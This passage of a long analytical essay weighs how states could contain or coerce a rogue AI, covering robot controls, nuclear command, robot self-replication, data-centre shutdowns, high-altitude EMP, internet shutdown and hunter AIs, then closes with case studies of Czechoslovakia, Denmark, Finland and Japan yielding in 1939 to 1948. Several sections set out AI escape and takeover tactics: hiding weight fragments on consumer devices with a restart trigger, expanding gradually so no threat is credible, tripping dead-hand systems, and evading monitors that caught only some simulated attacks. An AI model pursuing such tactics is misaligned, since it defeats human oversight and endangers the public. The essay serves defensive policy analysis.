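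Other rules would preserve human control. Robots would need a secure channel through which an authorised person could steer them away from danger, and a receiver for shutdown commands. They would have to shut down in a way that puts avoiding people ahead of avoiding vital infrastructure, which matters for a drone that can't simply stop in mid-air. An attacker who stole the keys to these channels could take over the robots or turn off the ones that people were using to defend themselves.

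The strictest proposals are bans. Vermeer and colleagues would prohibit the sale of armed, generally capable, AGI-enabled robots for any civilian purpose. They would also consider restricting unarmed robots that combine mobility, skilful hands and enough onboard computing power to run AGI, at least in sensitive places.

Vermeer and colleagues admit that most if not all broad restrictions would have economic costs, and that inspectors would struggle to check so many machines. Commercial incentives also work against restrictions, since companies are investing in humanoids precisely because one body could do many jobs. More than 90% of the humanoids built in 2025 came from Chinese suppliers, so an American ban would affect what Americans could buy but not most of what the world produces. They still want governments to set up the necessary institutions now, while designs are cheap to change.

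### Who would command the state's weapons

Comparing robots with state arsenals assumes that the state's weapons stay under human command. If an AI system could seize those weapons, or prevent people from using them, the number of robots it controlled would hardly matter. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) ask whether a country with AGI could disable a rival's nuclear weapons, and much of their reasoning also applies to an AI acting for itself.

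They are answering Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who, by their account, expects superintelligent AI to find an adversary's nuclear weapons with better sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones. A country that did this first could then dictate terms to everyone else.

Goldstein and Salib doubt that hacking a nuclear arsenal would be easy, partly because nuclear weapons are simple. The first ones contained no computers. Missiles use microprocessors for guidance, but engineers could build missiles with 1950s technology. The weapons are not on a network, so a hacker can't reach them directly. The United States also divides its arsenal among land-based missiles, bombers and submarines, so an attacker would have to deal with all three.

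Submarines are the hardest to find. AI could improve the sensors that search for them, but engine noise fades and scatters as it travels through churning seawater, and AI cannot recover a signal that never reaches the sensor. The disagreement therefore depends partly on whether submarines leave other traces that AI could detect, which neither side can settle by argument.

Aschenbrenner's billion drones would take about 500 years to build at the rate Ukraine reported for 2024, which was about 2 million a year. Building them much faster would require an enormous expansion of industry, which other countries would probably notice in time to respond.

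Goldstein and Salib concede that an AI might hack the systems that transmit launch orders. Blocking those orders would temporarily disarm a state, and forging them could start a war. An AI might instead deceive the people in charge, for example with a false warning of an attack, and the simplicity of the warheads would not prevent this. Such deception is more dangerous when missiles are on high alert, because leaders may think they have only minutes to decide.

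States could make their arsenals harder to disable. As far as is publicly known, only the US president can order an American launch, so the US government might give others that authority in case a drone killed the president. It might also build a "dead hand" that launched automatically unless someone regularly sent a coded message to cancel the launch. Goldstein and Salib also discuss a hidden stockpile that a weaker state could threaten to detonate in place, which might cause a nuclear winter. They call these measures extraordinarily dangerous. The dead hand could be the worst of them against an AI that was good at disrupting communications, since the AI might trigger a launch just by blocking the coded message.

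An arsenal that survives is not necessarily useful. Goldstein and Salib note that American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the stakes for the United States were too low to make a nuclear threat believable. A government's threat of a nuclear strike to recover one of its own ports would be even less believable, so it would have to rely on conventional forces.

Many conventional weapons need a crew to work, which is a safeguard. A software update can't make an ordinary howitzer load itself, and soldiers can refuse a suspicious order. Combat robots and drones need fewer people, and some could eventually need none. Armies that replace soldiers with robots save lives, but more of their military power could then be stolen.

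### If robots built robots

An AI system that had to capture its machines would be limited to those people had already built. If it could manufacture its own, the number would depend partly on how fast it could expand production. Published forecasts give some idea of how fast production might grow, but they assume human-run factories and paying customers.

Growth in industrial robots is modest. The International Federation of Robotics expects annual installations to rise from 655,000 in 2026 to 806,000 in 2029, or about 7% a year. At that rate, annual installations would take roughly ten years to double. Factories installed more than 600,000 robots in 2025, but the number in use rose by only about 410,000, so around 200,000 must have gone out of service.

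Forecasters expect humanoid shipments to grow much faster. Bank of America expects them to nearly double every year, from 90,000 in 2026 to 1.2 million in 2030. The 2026 forecast already looks high. If Counterpoint's count is right, companies would have to ship about 52,000 humanoids in the last three months of 2026 to reach it, more than three times as many as in the previous three months.

Forecasters also disagree about robotaxis. Global Times' *Chinese companies make new progress in driverless taxi development* reports that Goldman Sachs expects the world fleet to grow from 7,000 in 2025 to about 1 million in 2030 and 6 million in 2035. McKinsey's scenarios for 2035 range from 1 million to 2.5 million. Malinga's (2026) *Robotaxi market accelerates towards $159bn* reports that the research firm Berg Insight forecasts 1.53 million by 2036. The forecasts differ partly because forecasters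 make different guesses about regulators and passengers, who would matter little to a hostile AI system with its own factories.

If robots did all the work of building robots, production would accelerate because each new robot would add to the workforce. If each of 60,000 humanoids could build one more per year, after allowing for those that wear out, their number would double every year and reach 20 million, the approximate number of soldiers in the world, in a little over eight years. If their number doubled every three months, it would take about two years. Nobody has shown that robots can multiply at either rate, and the result depends almost entirely on the doubling time.

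If the number of humanoids doubled every year, they would still be outnumbered four to one just two years before they drew level. People who understood this might therefore start a preventive war, attacking the factories while the robots still looked few.

The calculation also assumes that robots do all the work, including mining metals, making chips and running power stations. If a humanoid takes 100 hours of human labour to build and robots take on only 90 of those hours, the same workforce can build at most ten times as many humanoids, and it can still halt production by walking out. People therefore have a great deal of leverage even if only a small share of the work requires them.

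Governments could deliberately preserve such a share. Vermeer and colleagues suggest banning fully automated production and delivery of hazardous materials where the benefits don't justify the risk. A similar rule for robot factories could require human approval and human labour at some step that machines couldn't easily take over. The rule would make robots more expensive, and any country that ignored it could produce them faster than its rivals.

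## What states could destroy if an AI spread across the world

An army that retook a port from an AI system would not have reached the system's copies in data centres abroad. People could threaten those copies only if they could find and destroy them, and the threat would be believable only if people could bear the damage to their own societies. That damage could be enormous, because the copies would depend on the same cables and power stations as hospitals, banks and waterworks.

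According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), shutting down a dangerous AI requires people to recognise the danger in time, trace it to machines they can reach, and stop those machines without creating a worse hazard. This is feasible when the model runs in one company's building, but it gets harder with every copy on another firm's servers or in another country.

### Cutting power to data centres

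Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) write in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* that shutting down an AI confined to data centres would be fairly simple technically. People would first have to find the right buildings, for instance by tracing the system's internet addresses. Barnett and colleagues are not sure that anyone could shut the AI down if it had spread to personal computers. They suggest further research into drastic measures: switching off parts of the electricity grid, disabling electronics over a wide area with electromagnetic pulses, and releasing cyber weapons that spread everywhere.

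People therefore have a strong reason to act early. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) describes a short period after a capable system escapes when it still depends on computers that people can identify, because it has not yet set up spares.

AI companies are building monitoring tools that could help in this period. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring alerts staff when an agent seems to be doing something dangerous. Staff must then pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI says the monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Anthropic tested its own monitoring on 40 simulated attacks. It caught only 8 of them in all ten trials and never caught 20.

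Once copies are running on several companies' machines, no single company can stop them all. *The Law of Stop* (2026) points out that no legal instrument requires firms that share a deployment to cooperate. Antivirus companies and internet registries worked together voluntarily against an earlier piece of malicious software, and one participant recalled that the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do".

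### A nuclear explosion in space

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (RAND, November 2025), Vermeer considers what would be left to try against a rogue AI that had spread around the world. He assumes that the AI poses an imminent threat to human well-being and the US government, and that it can keep going without human maintainers. He looks only at responses that could have global reach and that the United States might carry out alone and at short notice.

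The paper covers three options: a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, an internet shutdown, and specialised AI tools. It leaves out local measures, such as cutting power to data centres, and attempts to deter, coerce or persuade the AI. Vermeer nevertheless calls these alternatives likely critical to an overall strategy.

One purpose of the paper is to test ideas that others mention casually. Vermeer told Vox that "people throw out these wild options as viable possibilities" (Keating 2026, *How to kill a rogue AI*).

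A high-altitude electromagnetic pulse is a burst of electromagnetic energy from a nuclear explosion high above the ground. It begins with a very fast, intense pulse, continues with effects similar to lightning, and ends with a slower pulse that interacts with the Earth's magnetic field and can damage power lines. In Vermeer's plan, the fast pulse is meant to destroy electronics, and damage to the grid is mainly a side effect.

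The fast pulse creates an electric field that can reach about 50,000 volts per metre, and any wire in that field picks up a voltage. At that strength, an antenna 1 cm long would pick up 50,000 × 0.01 = 500 volts, which could permanently damage small components connected to it. Longer wires pick up more, so devices on long cables are especially vulnerable. Above a certain explosive power, a bigger bomb hardly strengthens the field.

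Buildings weaken the pulse. Inside a windowless building with metal siding, the field is a tenth as strong, at most 5,000 volts per metre, and the same antenna would pick up 50 volts. Masonry and concrete give less protection, but still a significant amount. Many modern devices have some protection against static electricity, which would also help against the fast pulse.

This makes the plan less likely to work, because large data centres may be among the better-protected buildings. The pulse could ruin the electronics in homes and leave the AI's computers working. It might still cut power to those computers by damaging the grid, but data centres usually have backup generators, and people need the grid too.

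An explosion less than 100 km up can affect more than a million square kilometres, but most of that area gets less than half of the peak field. The field exceeds 75% of its peak over only about 100,000 square kilometres, an area the size of South Korea. A higher explosion reaches further, but with a weaker pulse. Dividing the area that people want to cover by 100,000 gives the number of explosions they would need:

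| Area to cover | Size in km² | Explosions |
|---|---|---|
| Contiguous United States | About 8 million | About 80 |
| A tenth of the world's land | 15 million | 150 |
| All the world's land | 150 million | 1,500 |

Vermeer gives roughly 50 to 100 for the contiguous United States and about 150 for a tenth of the world's land. The last row extends his calculation. The true numbers would be somewhat higher, because the areas would have to overlap to leave no gaps. But they could be much lower if the AI depended on a limited number of data centres in known locations.

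The explosions would have to be spaced out, because each one ionises the atmosphere, which then has to recover before another can produce a full pulse. Nobody knows how long that takes. An AI that survived the first explosions could use the wait to protect itself.

### Vermeer's four conditions

Vermeer thinks the pulse would be viable only under four conditions. It would have to damage enough of the electronics the AI relies on. The United States would need enough suitable warheads, and missiles or other vehicles to deliver them. The attack would have to do more harm to the AI's plans than to people's efforts to survive. And other nuclear states would have to refrain from a massive counterattack.

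People can't check the first condition without setting off an electromagnetic pulse. In 1962 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb about 400 km above the Pacific, in a test called Starfish Prime, and some street lights failed in Hawaii. But that is little evidence of how a pulse would affect a modern data centre.

The supply of weapons may be less of a problem. The 150 explosions would use little more than 1% of the world's nuclear warheads, though the United States owns only some of them and not all would be suitable.

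The third condition is harder to meet. If the AI had shielded robots, or backups it could restore itself from, the attack might hurt it only briefly. Meanwhile, people would have destroyed much of the computing, communications and power they needed to fight it.

The attack would look to other governments like the start of a nuclear war. Vermeer notes that even America's partners might respond in kind, since the explosions would cripple their infrastructure too. The United States could warn them and try to prove its intentions, but that would take time and require their trust. This would weaken the case for the pulse, which was attractive because one country could use it quickly and alone.

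Vermeer considers it extremely unlikely that all four conditions would hold, especially for a global attack. Even if each had an independent 80% chance of holding, the chance of all four holding would be only about 41%. Where people can identify specific targets, he thinks other responses would probably be better, such as cutting power to a group of data centres or to a region.

### Shutting down the internet

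A rogue AI could use the internet to copy itself and coordinate its copies. Shutting down the internet would hinder both, but no single switch turns it off. Vermeer examines three ways to shut it down, which people might combine.

A state could try to shut down the internet by attacking the border gateway protocol, which networks use to share which addresses they can reach. If all the large companies that run the internet's backbone withdrew their routes at once, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable. But the US government would need to control nearly all of these companies simultaneously, and most are probably outside the United States. Monitoring systems might also reverse the change automatically, and a capable AI might find routes through smaller networks.

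A newer system checks that routes are genuine, using cryptographic certificates anchored by five regional registries. A government that controlled the registries could do a lot of damage. Few networks use the system yet. If more adopt it, the internet will be safer from ordinary attackers but easier for a government to shut down.

Attacking the domain name system may be more practical. This system translates website names into the numerical addresses that computers use. Twelve organisations run the 13 root servers at the top of the system, which have nearly 2,000 copies around the world. Nine of the organisations are based in the United States and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. If the root servers went down, stored records would keep the internet working for a while, but after about a day most lookups would fail and people would struggle to find anything online. An AI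 could keep a list of numerical addresses, so this attack might do more to disrupt the human response than to stop the AI.

States' remaining option is to disconnect cables and exchange points, the sites where networks pass traffic to one another. There are more than 1,500 active exchange points and over 600 active or planned submarine cables, but a few sites carry a disproportionate share of the traffic. Vermeer cites an estimate that 50% to 70% of all internet traffic in 2016 passed through data centres in Loudoun County, Virginia. He thinks disabling the 10 to 20 biggest exchange points and important groups of cables would disrupt most traffic. Some would still get through over satellites and private connections, and he considers a complete physical disconnection impossible in the time available.

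A partial shutdown would hinder copying far more than coordination. Suppose the AI's weights take up a terabyte. At 100 megabits per second, a copy takes about 22 hours to send. If the shutdown cut the speed to a thousandth of that, sending a copy would take two and a half years, but a message of a few hundred words would still arrive in less than a second. Copies that already existed could go on working together, so a shutdown would do the most good before there were many of them.

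None of these methods would destroy the AI. People would still have to hunt down the copies, and organise the hunt without the internet. They would also have to live without the payments, traffic control and industrial systems that depend on it.

### Sending one AI after another

Vermeer thinks specialised AI tools are more likely to work than the other options, but nobody has built the ones he describes, and they would bring their own dangers.

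One idea, which he credits to his RAND colleague Edward Geist, is "digital vermin". These programs would spread from computer to computer and use up processing power on useless calculations, leaving less for the rogue AI. They would need to break into new systems and modify themselves faster than the AI could wipe them out. Ideally they would have a kill switch so that people could remove them after the crisis, though the AI might find the switch and use it first.

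The other idea is a "hunter/killer" AI, which would look for copies of the rogue AI and delete them. People could give it whole data centres to run on, while the rogue AI would have to run on machines it had broken into. But the hunter would have to be strong enough to beat the rogue AI and also stay under human control. Vermeer suspects that these requirements may conflict, because the restrictions that kept the hunter obedient could make it lose. If people removed those restrictions, the hunter might go rogue too.

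Vermeer suggests using the measures in layers, starting with the AI tools and keeping the pulse as a last resort. The AI tools come first because a hunter AI that spreads through the internet needs the internet to be working. He also concludes that governments should plan together before a crisis, since coordinated local and national responses would probably work better than anything the United States could do alone. RAND has started to rehearse such a crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on an exercise about a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents.

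### Copies that wait

Even a successful shutdown might not last. Gruetzemacher distinguishes containing an AI, which means stopping it from acting freely, from neutralising it, which means making sure it can't come back. If people only contain the AI, it may return once they restore power and networks.

An AI could prepare for this. In Gruetzemacher's example, the AI splits its weights among many consumer devices and leaves behind a small program that monitors the news. When the program finds reports that people are lifting the restrictions, it restarts the AI. The AI might then run very slowly, but it would have learned from its first attempt.

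A search would have to be almost perfect to find every hidden copy of the AI. If the AI had hidden 20 complete copies and people had a 95% chance of finding each one, they would find them all only about 36% of the time. With 100 copies, the chance falls below 1%. Gruetzemacher says the only sure method is to leave some or all of the restrictions in place indefinitely. Replacing the networks and computers would give almost as much confidence but would be very expensive, and Gruetzemacher doubts people would do it unless the damage was already close to existential.

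To threaten an AI effectively, people may not need to find every copy of it. An AI with work to do would still lose heavily if it lost its data centres, because a set of weights hidden on a laptop can't run a port. The threat is much weaker against an AI that can wait, since one surviving copy might be enough to start again years later.

### Who would maintain the machines

States would have much less reason to consider nuclear explosions if the AI still needed people to maintain its hardware. Vermeer's paper on rogue AI assumes that the AI wouldn't need people, which his earlier work suggests is a large assumption.

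*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a study RAND published in May 2025, examines whether an AI could kill every human using nuclear war, disease or climate change. Vermeer, who co-wrote the study, describes the results in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. Even if an AI launched all the world's nuclear weapons, some people would probably survive. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, but a combination of diseases might kill nearly everyone if the AI could also reach communities that had isolated themselves. A few hundred million tonnes of very powerful greenhouse gases could make the planet uninhabitable.

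The team concluded that an AI would need to do four things to cause human extinction. It would have to adopt extinction as an objective, gain control of the necessary physical systems, and persuade people to help it and hide what it was doing. It would also have to keep operating without human support as society collapsed, to kill the survivors.

The need to keep running without people would severely constrain an AI. Gruetzemacher lists five kinds of infrastructure that an advanced AI would need to operate around the world: data centres, networks, robots, factories, and power generation and distribution. People currently keep all of these running. An AI that killed people too early would lose its power supply, while one that waited until robots could do the work would give people more time to notice. As long as the AI depended on people, a threat to stop working could be more believable than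 a threat to bomb it, because people could stop gradually and go back to work if the AI complied.

In *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory objects that an AI could take control without killing nearly everyone. Its example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed about 1,150 people, roughly 0.01% of the Dutch population of 9 million, and was followed by the country's surrender. That figure understates the deaths involved in the conquest because it leaves out everyone killed in the fighting before the bombing. But the general point is right. Conquerors usually aim to break resistance, and an AI in control could take as long as it liked over anything else.

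A commenter on the reply defended RAND on the grounds that the study had deliberately asked only about extinction. That is fair, and the study may well be right that extinction would be difficult. But this finding offers little reassurance about control. An AI's dependence on people protects them much less if it wants to be in charge than if it wants everyone dead, because an AI in control could make people run the power stations. It could do this with threats, or just by paying wages to workers who did not know whom they were working for.

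Those workers could still sabotage equipment or strike, but they would have to act together, and an AI that controlled the food supply might outlast them.

### Whether an AI would believe the threat

A threat that would ruin the people making it is hard to believe. Suppose a shutdown of power and networks would destroy 0.6 of everything people value, whether or not it stopped the AI. If the AI were about to take everything, a shutdown with a 10% chance of stopping it would still be slightly better than giving in, because the expected loss would be 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.96 instead of 1. But if the AI were going to take only half, people would lose more from the shutdown than from giving in. The AI would know that and could ignore the threat.

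The largest threats are therefore believable mainly in the worst cases. An AI could exploit this by expanding gradually, so that no single step would justify a national blackout.

The main objection is that the United States and the Soviet Union deterred each other for decades with threats that would have ruined both. But each mostly threatened to retaliate after a nuclear attack, when it would have had little left to protect. People facing an AI would often have to cause the ruin themselves, while they still had a lot to lose and without knowing whether it would work.

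Smaller threats are easier to believe, and Gruetzemacher proposes a series of increasingly severe ones. People would first isolate a system or a single data centre, then shut down networks, groups of data centres and robots, and only then consider an emergency shutdown of power and production, which could interrupt food, water and medical care for billions. But Gruetzemacher expects that an AI too widespread to stop at one data centre would probably be in many, not just two or three. After a modest first step, people might have no moderate threats left.

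An automatic shutdown would remove the doubt about whether people would go through with it. But like a nuclear "dead hand", it could go off by mistake or be triggered by the AI. Gruetzemacher thinks automatic triggers are generally unsuitable for the most destructive measures.

A better way to make the threat believable is to reduce the harm from carrying it out. Gruetzemacher recommends stockpiling food and medicine and building spare capacity into power systems, so that officials would be more willing to order a shutdown. Suppose these preparations reduced the loss in the earlier example from 0.6 to 0.2, and the AI would still take half of what was left if the shutdown failed. People would then do better to carry out the threat than to give up half if the shutdown had more than a 25% chance of working.

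Governments could also make infrastructure harder for an AI to attack. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult, but we should try* argues that defences that could stop a superintelligence would also protect against people who used an obedient one to seize power. Gruetzemacher expects stronger defences to deter an AI by making a takeover harder to plan. But he warns that an AI that knows it will soon be replaced may take significant risks anyway.

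## Historical cases in which the weaker side yielded

Between 1939 and 1948, four governments gave in to much stronger opponents. Czechoslovakia and Denmark yielded to Germany with almost no fighting. Finland fought the Soviet Union twice before accepting its terms, and Japan surrendered to the Allies after a long war it had already lost at sea and in the air. Each government had to judge whether the stronger side would carry out its threats and whether it would keep its promises afterwards. An AI system facing an army, or people facing a stronger AI, would have to make the same judgments. These cases were chosen because the weaker side yielded, so they can show what happened after it yielded but not how often threats succeed.

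### Czechoslovakia, 1939

Czechoslovakia had already given Germany its mostly German-speaking borderlands, which contained most of its fortifications, under the Munich Agreement of September 1938. On 14 March 1939 Slovakia declared independence under German pressure, as Radio Prague International's *March 15, 1939* recounts. President Emil Hácha went to Berlin to plead for what remained of the country.

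The German diplomat Walther Hewel kept the minutes, *Record of a meeting between Hitler and Czech president Hacha*. The meeting began at 1:15 a.m. Hitler told Hácha that the German army would invade at six that morning. If the Czechs fought, he said, their army would cease to exist within two days. He promised them more autonomy than they had ever had under Austria if they let the Germans in. He claimed to have a division ready for every Czech battalion, which would mean more than ten German soldiers for each Czech one.

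Germany was going to take the country by brute force whether or not Hácha complied. He asked whether Germany only wanted to disarm the Czech army, and suggested that this might be done some other way. Hitler replied that his decision was irrevocable. Hitler used the threat to stop the Czechs from resisting, which would spare his own troops a fight.

Accounts differ on what made Hácha sign. In Hewel's minutes, Hácha accepts early on that resistance would be foolish, and nobody mentions bombing Prague. According to the Nuremberg judgment, reproduced on the history website PHDN, Hermann Göring, the head of the German air force, threatened to destroy the city completely. Radio Prague International reports that Hácha refused to sign until he heard this threat, and then collapsed. Henderson (1939), in *British Blue Book*, reports that Göring did not deny making the threat when the British ambassador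 challenged him two months later. But Göring claimed that the Czech government had already agreed when he made it, and had only warned that it could not guarantee that every battalion would obey.

Göring had reason to make the signature look voluntary, but even in his version he threatened a whole city because one battalion might disobey. Hácha had raised this problem when he asked how he could hold back an entire nation in four hours.

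Hácha signed a very short text, *Agreement between Hitler and Dr. Hacha* (1939), in which he "confidently placed" the fate of his people in Hitler's hands and Hitler promised the autonomous development of their national life. The agreement does not define autonomy or give the Czechs a remedy if Germany breaks its word.

Germany turned the Czech lands into a "protectorate". Hácha remained its president, but a German official could overrule him. After student protests that autumn, the Germans executed nine people and closed the universities. In 1941 Reinhard Heydrich took charge and ordered hundreds of executions. After Czechoslovak agents killed him the following year, the Germans wiped out the village of Lidice. They also murdered most of the protectorate's Jews.

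Hácha got part of what he wanted, since Prague came through the war largely intact. But his surrender also strengthened Germany against other countries, because the Germans acquired the Czech army's equipment undamaged, including tanks that they used against France in 1940.

### Denmark, 1940 to 1943

German troops crossed the Danish border at 4:15 a.m. on 9 April 1940, while others landed from ships. Denmark had about 15,000 soldiers, mostly flat country to defend, and no prospect of timely help. It was also unprepared. *Extracts from a dispatch from the British Minister in Copenhagen* (Howard Smith, 1940), quoted by PHDN, describes three small German transports steaming towards the capital's harbour at about five o'clock. It adds that the War Ministry's chief permanent official drove past a sentry and didn't realise the man was German until a bullet went through his lapels.

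According to a record in the Nuremberg transcript on PHDN, the German minister in Copenhagen told the Danish foreign minister that bombers would soon be over the city, with orders not to bomb until further notice. He said it was up to the Danes to prevent resistance. In return, Germany would guarantee Denmark's territory and political independence and would not interfere in its internal government. When the foreign minister hesitated, the German minister pressed for a quick answer, "not least to avoid air bombardment".

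Germany's coercion of Denmark in April 1940 was better designed than most. The bombers showed that Germany could carry out its threat, but they had not yet done so. The Danes knew exactly what Germany wanted and could comply with a single order, and the guarantee gave them something to gain by complying. The government stopped the fighting at six o'clock, after less than two hours. Bunkermuseum Hanstholm's *9th April 1940* reports that 16 Danes and two or three Germans died.

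For three years under German occupation, Denmark kept its king, parliament, courts, police and a small army. In March 1943 it held a parliamentary election with a turnout of about 90%. Germany benefited too, because Danish farms supplied it with food and Danish officials ran the country, so the occupation needed few Germans.

Germany did not fully keep its promise not to interfere. In 1941 the Danish government arrested communists and banned their party under German pressure, although the constitution protected them. Strikes and sabotage spread in the summer of 1943, and on 28 August Germany demanded that the government ban strikes and introduce the death penalty for sabotage. The government refused, and the next day the Germans declared martial law and disarmed the army. Danish sailors sank much of their fleet to keep the Germans from taking it. The cabinet stopped governing, leaving civil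 servants to run the administration.

The deal failed partly because the government had made promises about the Danish people's behaviour, which it did not fully control. But the years of self-rule had some benefit. When the Germans tried to round up Denmark's Jews in October 1943, Danes helped more than 7,000 escape to Sweden, and the Germans deported fewer than 500.

### Finland, 1939 to 1948

Stalin asked for islands in the Gulf of Finland, a strip of land near Leningrad and a naval base on the Finnish coast, and offered about twice as much land elsewhere in exchange. The Finns refused, and on 30 November 1939 the Soviet Union, with about 170 million people, attacked Finland, which had 3.7 million. The next day, the Soviet Union recognised a rival Finnish government of exiled communists.

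The Finns fought far better than either side had expected. About 25,000 of them died, compared with roughly 127,000 Soviet dead and missing. But by March 1940 the Finns were close to exhaustion, and they made peace. They gave up about a tenth of their territory, including their second-largest city, and more than 400,000 people had to find new homes. The Soviet Union dropped the rival Finnish government it had set up and dealt with the elected one.

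These terms were much worse than Stalin's offer of the previous autumn. If he would have demanded nothing more after that offer, Finland lost a great deal by refusing it. But Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania accepted Soviet bases in 1939, and the Soviet Union annexed all three in 1940. Nobody knows whether it would have annexed Finland too if the Finns had accepted. The rival government suggests that Stalin was willing to take the whole country, although he set it up only after the Finns had refused.

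Finland joined Germany's attack on the Soviet Union in 1941 to recover its lost land. In June 1944 a large Soviet offensive broke through, and the Soviet government asked for a written statement that Finland was ready to capitulate. The Finns held on with the help of German weapons, and the front stabilised in July.

In the armistice that September, Finland accepted the 1940 border again and gave up its Arctic coast. It also leased the Soviet Union a base close to Helsinki and agreed to drive out the German troops in the north, which meant fighting its former partner. It had to deliver $300 million of goods as reparations, half of what the Soviet Union had demanded in the spring. Continued resistance probably helped to reduce the demand, but Stalin also wanted his divisions for the advance on Germany, and the two influences are hard to separate.

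The Soviet army did not occupy Finland, though a control commission with a Soviet head supervised the armistice until 1947. In February 1948 Stalin proposed a treaty like the ones he had just signed with Hungary and Romania. The Finns negotiated a narrower treaty. They promised to resist any attack by Germany or its allies on Finland, or on the Soviet Union through Finland, and Soviet troops would help only if both governments agreed. Three months after the treaty was signed, the communist-led alliance lost heavily in Finland's parliamentary election and left the government.

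Finland gave up part of its freedom of action in this settlement with the Soviet Union. It turned down American aid under the Marshall Plan, and for decades its politicians and newspapers were careful not to offend the Soviets. But it kept an elected government and its own army, and in 1956 the Soviet Union returned the base near Helsinki.

### Japan, 1945

By the summer of 1945, Japan could no longer win the war. American ships were blockading it and bombers had burned most of its large cities. Japan still had a large army at home, which planned to inflict such heavy losses on an invasion force that the Allies would offer better terms. The United States intended to land in southern Kyushu around 1 November and near Tokyo around 1 March 1946. American planners had reason to expect hard fighting because, as FPRI's *Ending the Pacific War* (2009) notes, they had not seen a single Japanese military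 unit surrender during the Pacific war.

On 26 July the Allies issued the Potsdam Declaration, which demanded surrender and threatened "prompt and utter destruction". Chijiwa's *Reconsidering the Atomic Bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki by the United States* identifies several weaknesses in this threat. The declaration did not mention the atomic bomb and set no deadline. It reached Tokyo by radio instead of through diplomats, and one minister argued that the government shouldn't answer anything so unofficial. Stalin had also not signed it. The Soviet Union was still neutral towards Japan, whose leaders hoped it would help them negotiate a milder peace.

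The main events then followed within nine days (times are Japanese):

| August 1945 | Event |
|---|---|
| 6th, morning | The United States drops an atomic bomb on Hiroshima |
| 7th, afternoon | Foreign Minister Togo tells his ambassador in Moscow to press for an answer on mediation |
| 8th, noon | The ambassador reports that the Soviet foreign minister will see him that night |
| 8th, 4:40 p.m. | Togo meets Emperor Hirohito |
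| 8th, 11 p.m. | The Soviet foreign minister gives the ambassador a declaration of war |
| 9th, after midnight | Soviet forces invade Japanese-held Manchuria |
| 9th, morning | The Supreme War Council meets, and hears of the Nagasaki bomb during the meeting |
| 10th, early hours | The emperor decides to accept the Potsdam terms on one condition |
| 14th | The emperor decides to accept the Allied reply |

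### The dispute over what decided it

The historian Sadao Asada thinks the atomic bomb was decisive in Japan's surrender. In *Tsuyoshi Hasegawa vs. Sadao Asada*, an exchange of letters, Asada argues that the army's leaders wanted to fight on even after the Soviet attack, and gave way only because the emperor ordered it. In his view, the shock of the bomb moved the emperor, who understood its power because he was a scientist. Asada's main evidence is that Hirohito told Togo on 8 August, before the Soviet attack, that such a weapon made it less and less possible to continue the war.

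Hasegawa (2007) notes in *The Atomic Bombs and the Soviet Invasion* that after Hiroshima, Togo kept pursuing Soviet mediation and the Supreme War Council did not meet for three days. After the Soviet attack, the council met within hours and argued for the first time over which surrender terms to accept, and the news from Nagasaki did not change anyone's position.

The emperor's official annals, published in 2014, have strengthened Hasegawa's side. They put Togo's meeting with the emperor at 4:40 p.m. on 8 August, not that morning as historians had thought. Chijiwa observes that the ambassador's telegram had arrived by then, so both men presumably knew that the long-awaited Soviet answer might come that night. When the emperor said he wanted to end the war quickly, he may therefore have meant through Moscow. The bomb could still have made him willing to accept worse terms through Moscow, but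 his words no longer show that he had decided to surrender to the United States.

In *Bombing to Win*, the political scientist Robert Pape (1996) calls Japan the most successful case of modern military coercion. He classes the bombing of civilians there as a failure, the effect of the atomic threat as uncertain, and denial as a success. In his view, Japan's leaders gave up when they stopped believing that they could defend the home islands. Wilson (2007), in *The Winning Weapon?*, similarly argues that Japan surrendered when its plans failed. It had hoped to negotiate through the Soviet Union or to make an invasion too bloody. Both plans could still have worked after Hiroshima, but the Soviet attack ruled them out.

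American leaders had expected that Soviet entry into the war could bring about Japan's surrender. The Association for Asian Studies' *Learning from Truman's Decision* quotes General Marshall's advice that it might well be "the decisive action levering them into capitulation".

The atomic bomb may have worked partly through denial. Prime Minister Suzuki testified in December 1945 that the council had planned to defeat a landing, but then concluded that an enemy with such a weapon would not need to land. If so, the bomb made the army's plan pointless as well as killing more than 100,000 people. But War Minister Anami went on preparing for a landing, and army planners thought atomic bombs would be hard to use where the two armies were close together.

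Hasegawa puts more weight on politics than on military plans. The Soviet attack ended the hope of mediation and raised the prospect of Soviet troops in Japan itself. On 13 August, Suzuki warned that if Japan delayed further, the Soviet Union would take Hokkaido, the large northern island. He said Japan should end the war while it could still deal with the United States.

The leaders' later statements are poor evidence for any of these views, because they told different people different things. The emperor's broadcast to the nation on 15 August mentioned a "new and most cruel bomb" but not the Soviet attack, while his message to the armed forces two days later mentioned the Soviet attack instead. Chijiwa found that a draft of the broadcast gave the failure of mediation as the reason for surrender, and that the cabinet removed the sentence. The emperor's adviser Kido said that the bombs alone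 could have ended the war, but he had supported the Soviet mediation plan, and crediting the Soviet attack would have meant admitting that the plan was a blunder. Asada adds that the government destroyed many of its records before the Americans arrived.

On balance, the timing suggests that the Soviet attack forced Japan's decision, but not that it would have been enough without the atomic bombs. The diary of Kawabe, the army's deputy chief of staff, shows far more alarm at the Soviet attack, yet when he was asked in 1949 whether the attack or the bombs had mattered more, he could not say. Hasegawa thinks that Soviet entry alone would almost certainly have brought surrender before November and that the two bombs alone would not have. His view of the two bombs is little guide to a longer bombing campaign. The United States expected to have seven bombs by November, and Hasegawa concedes that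 nobody can say what all seven would have done.

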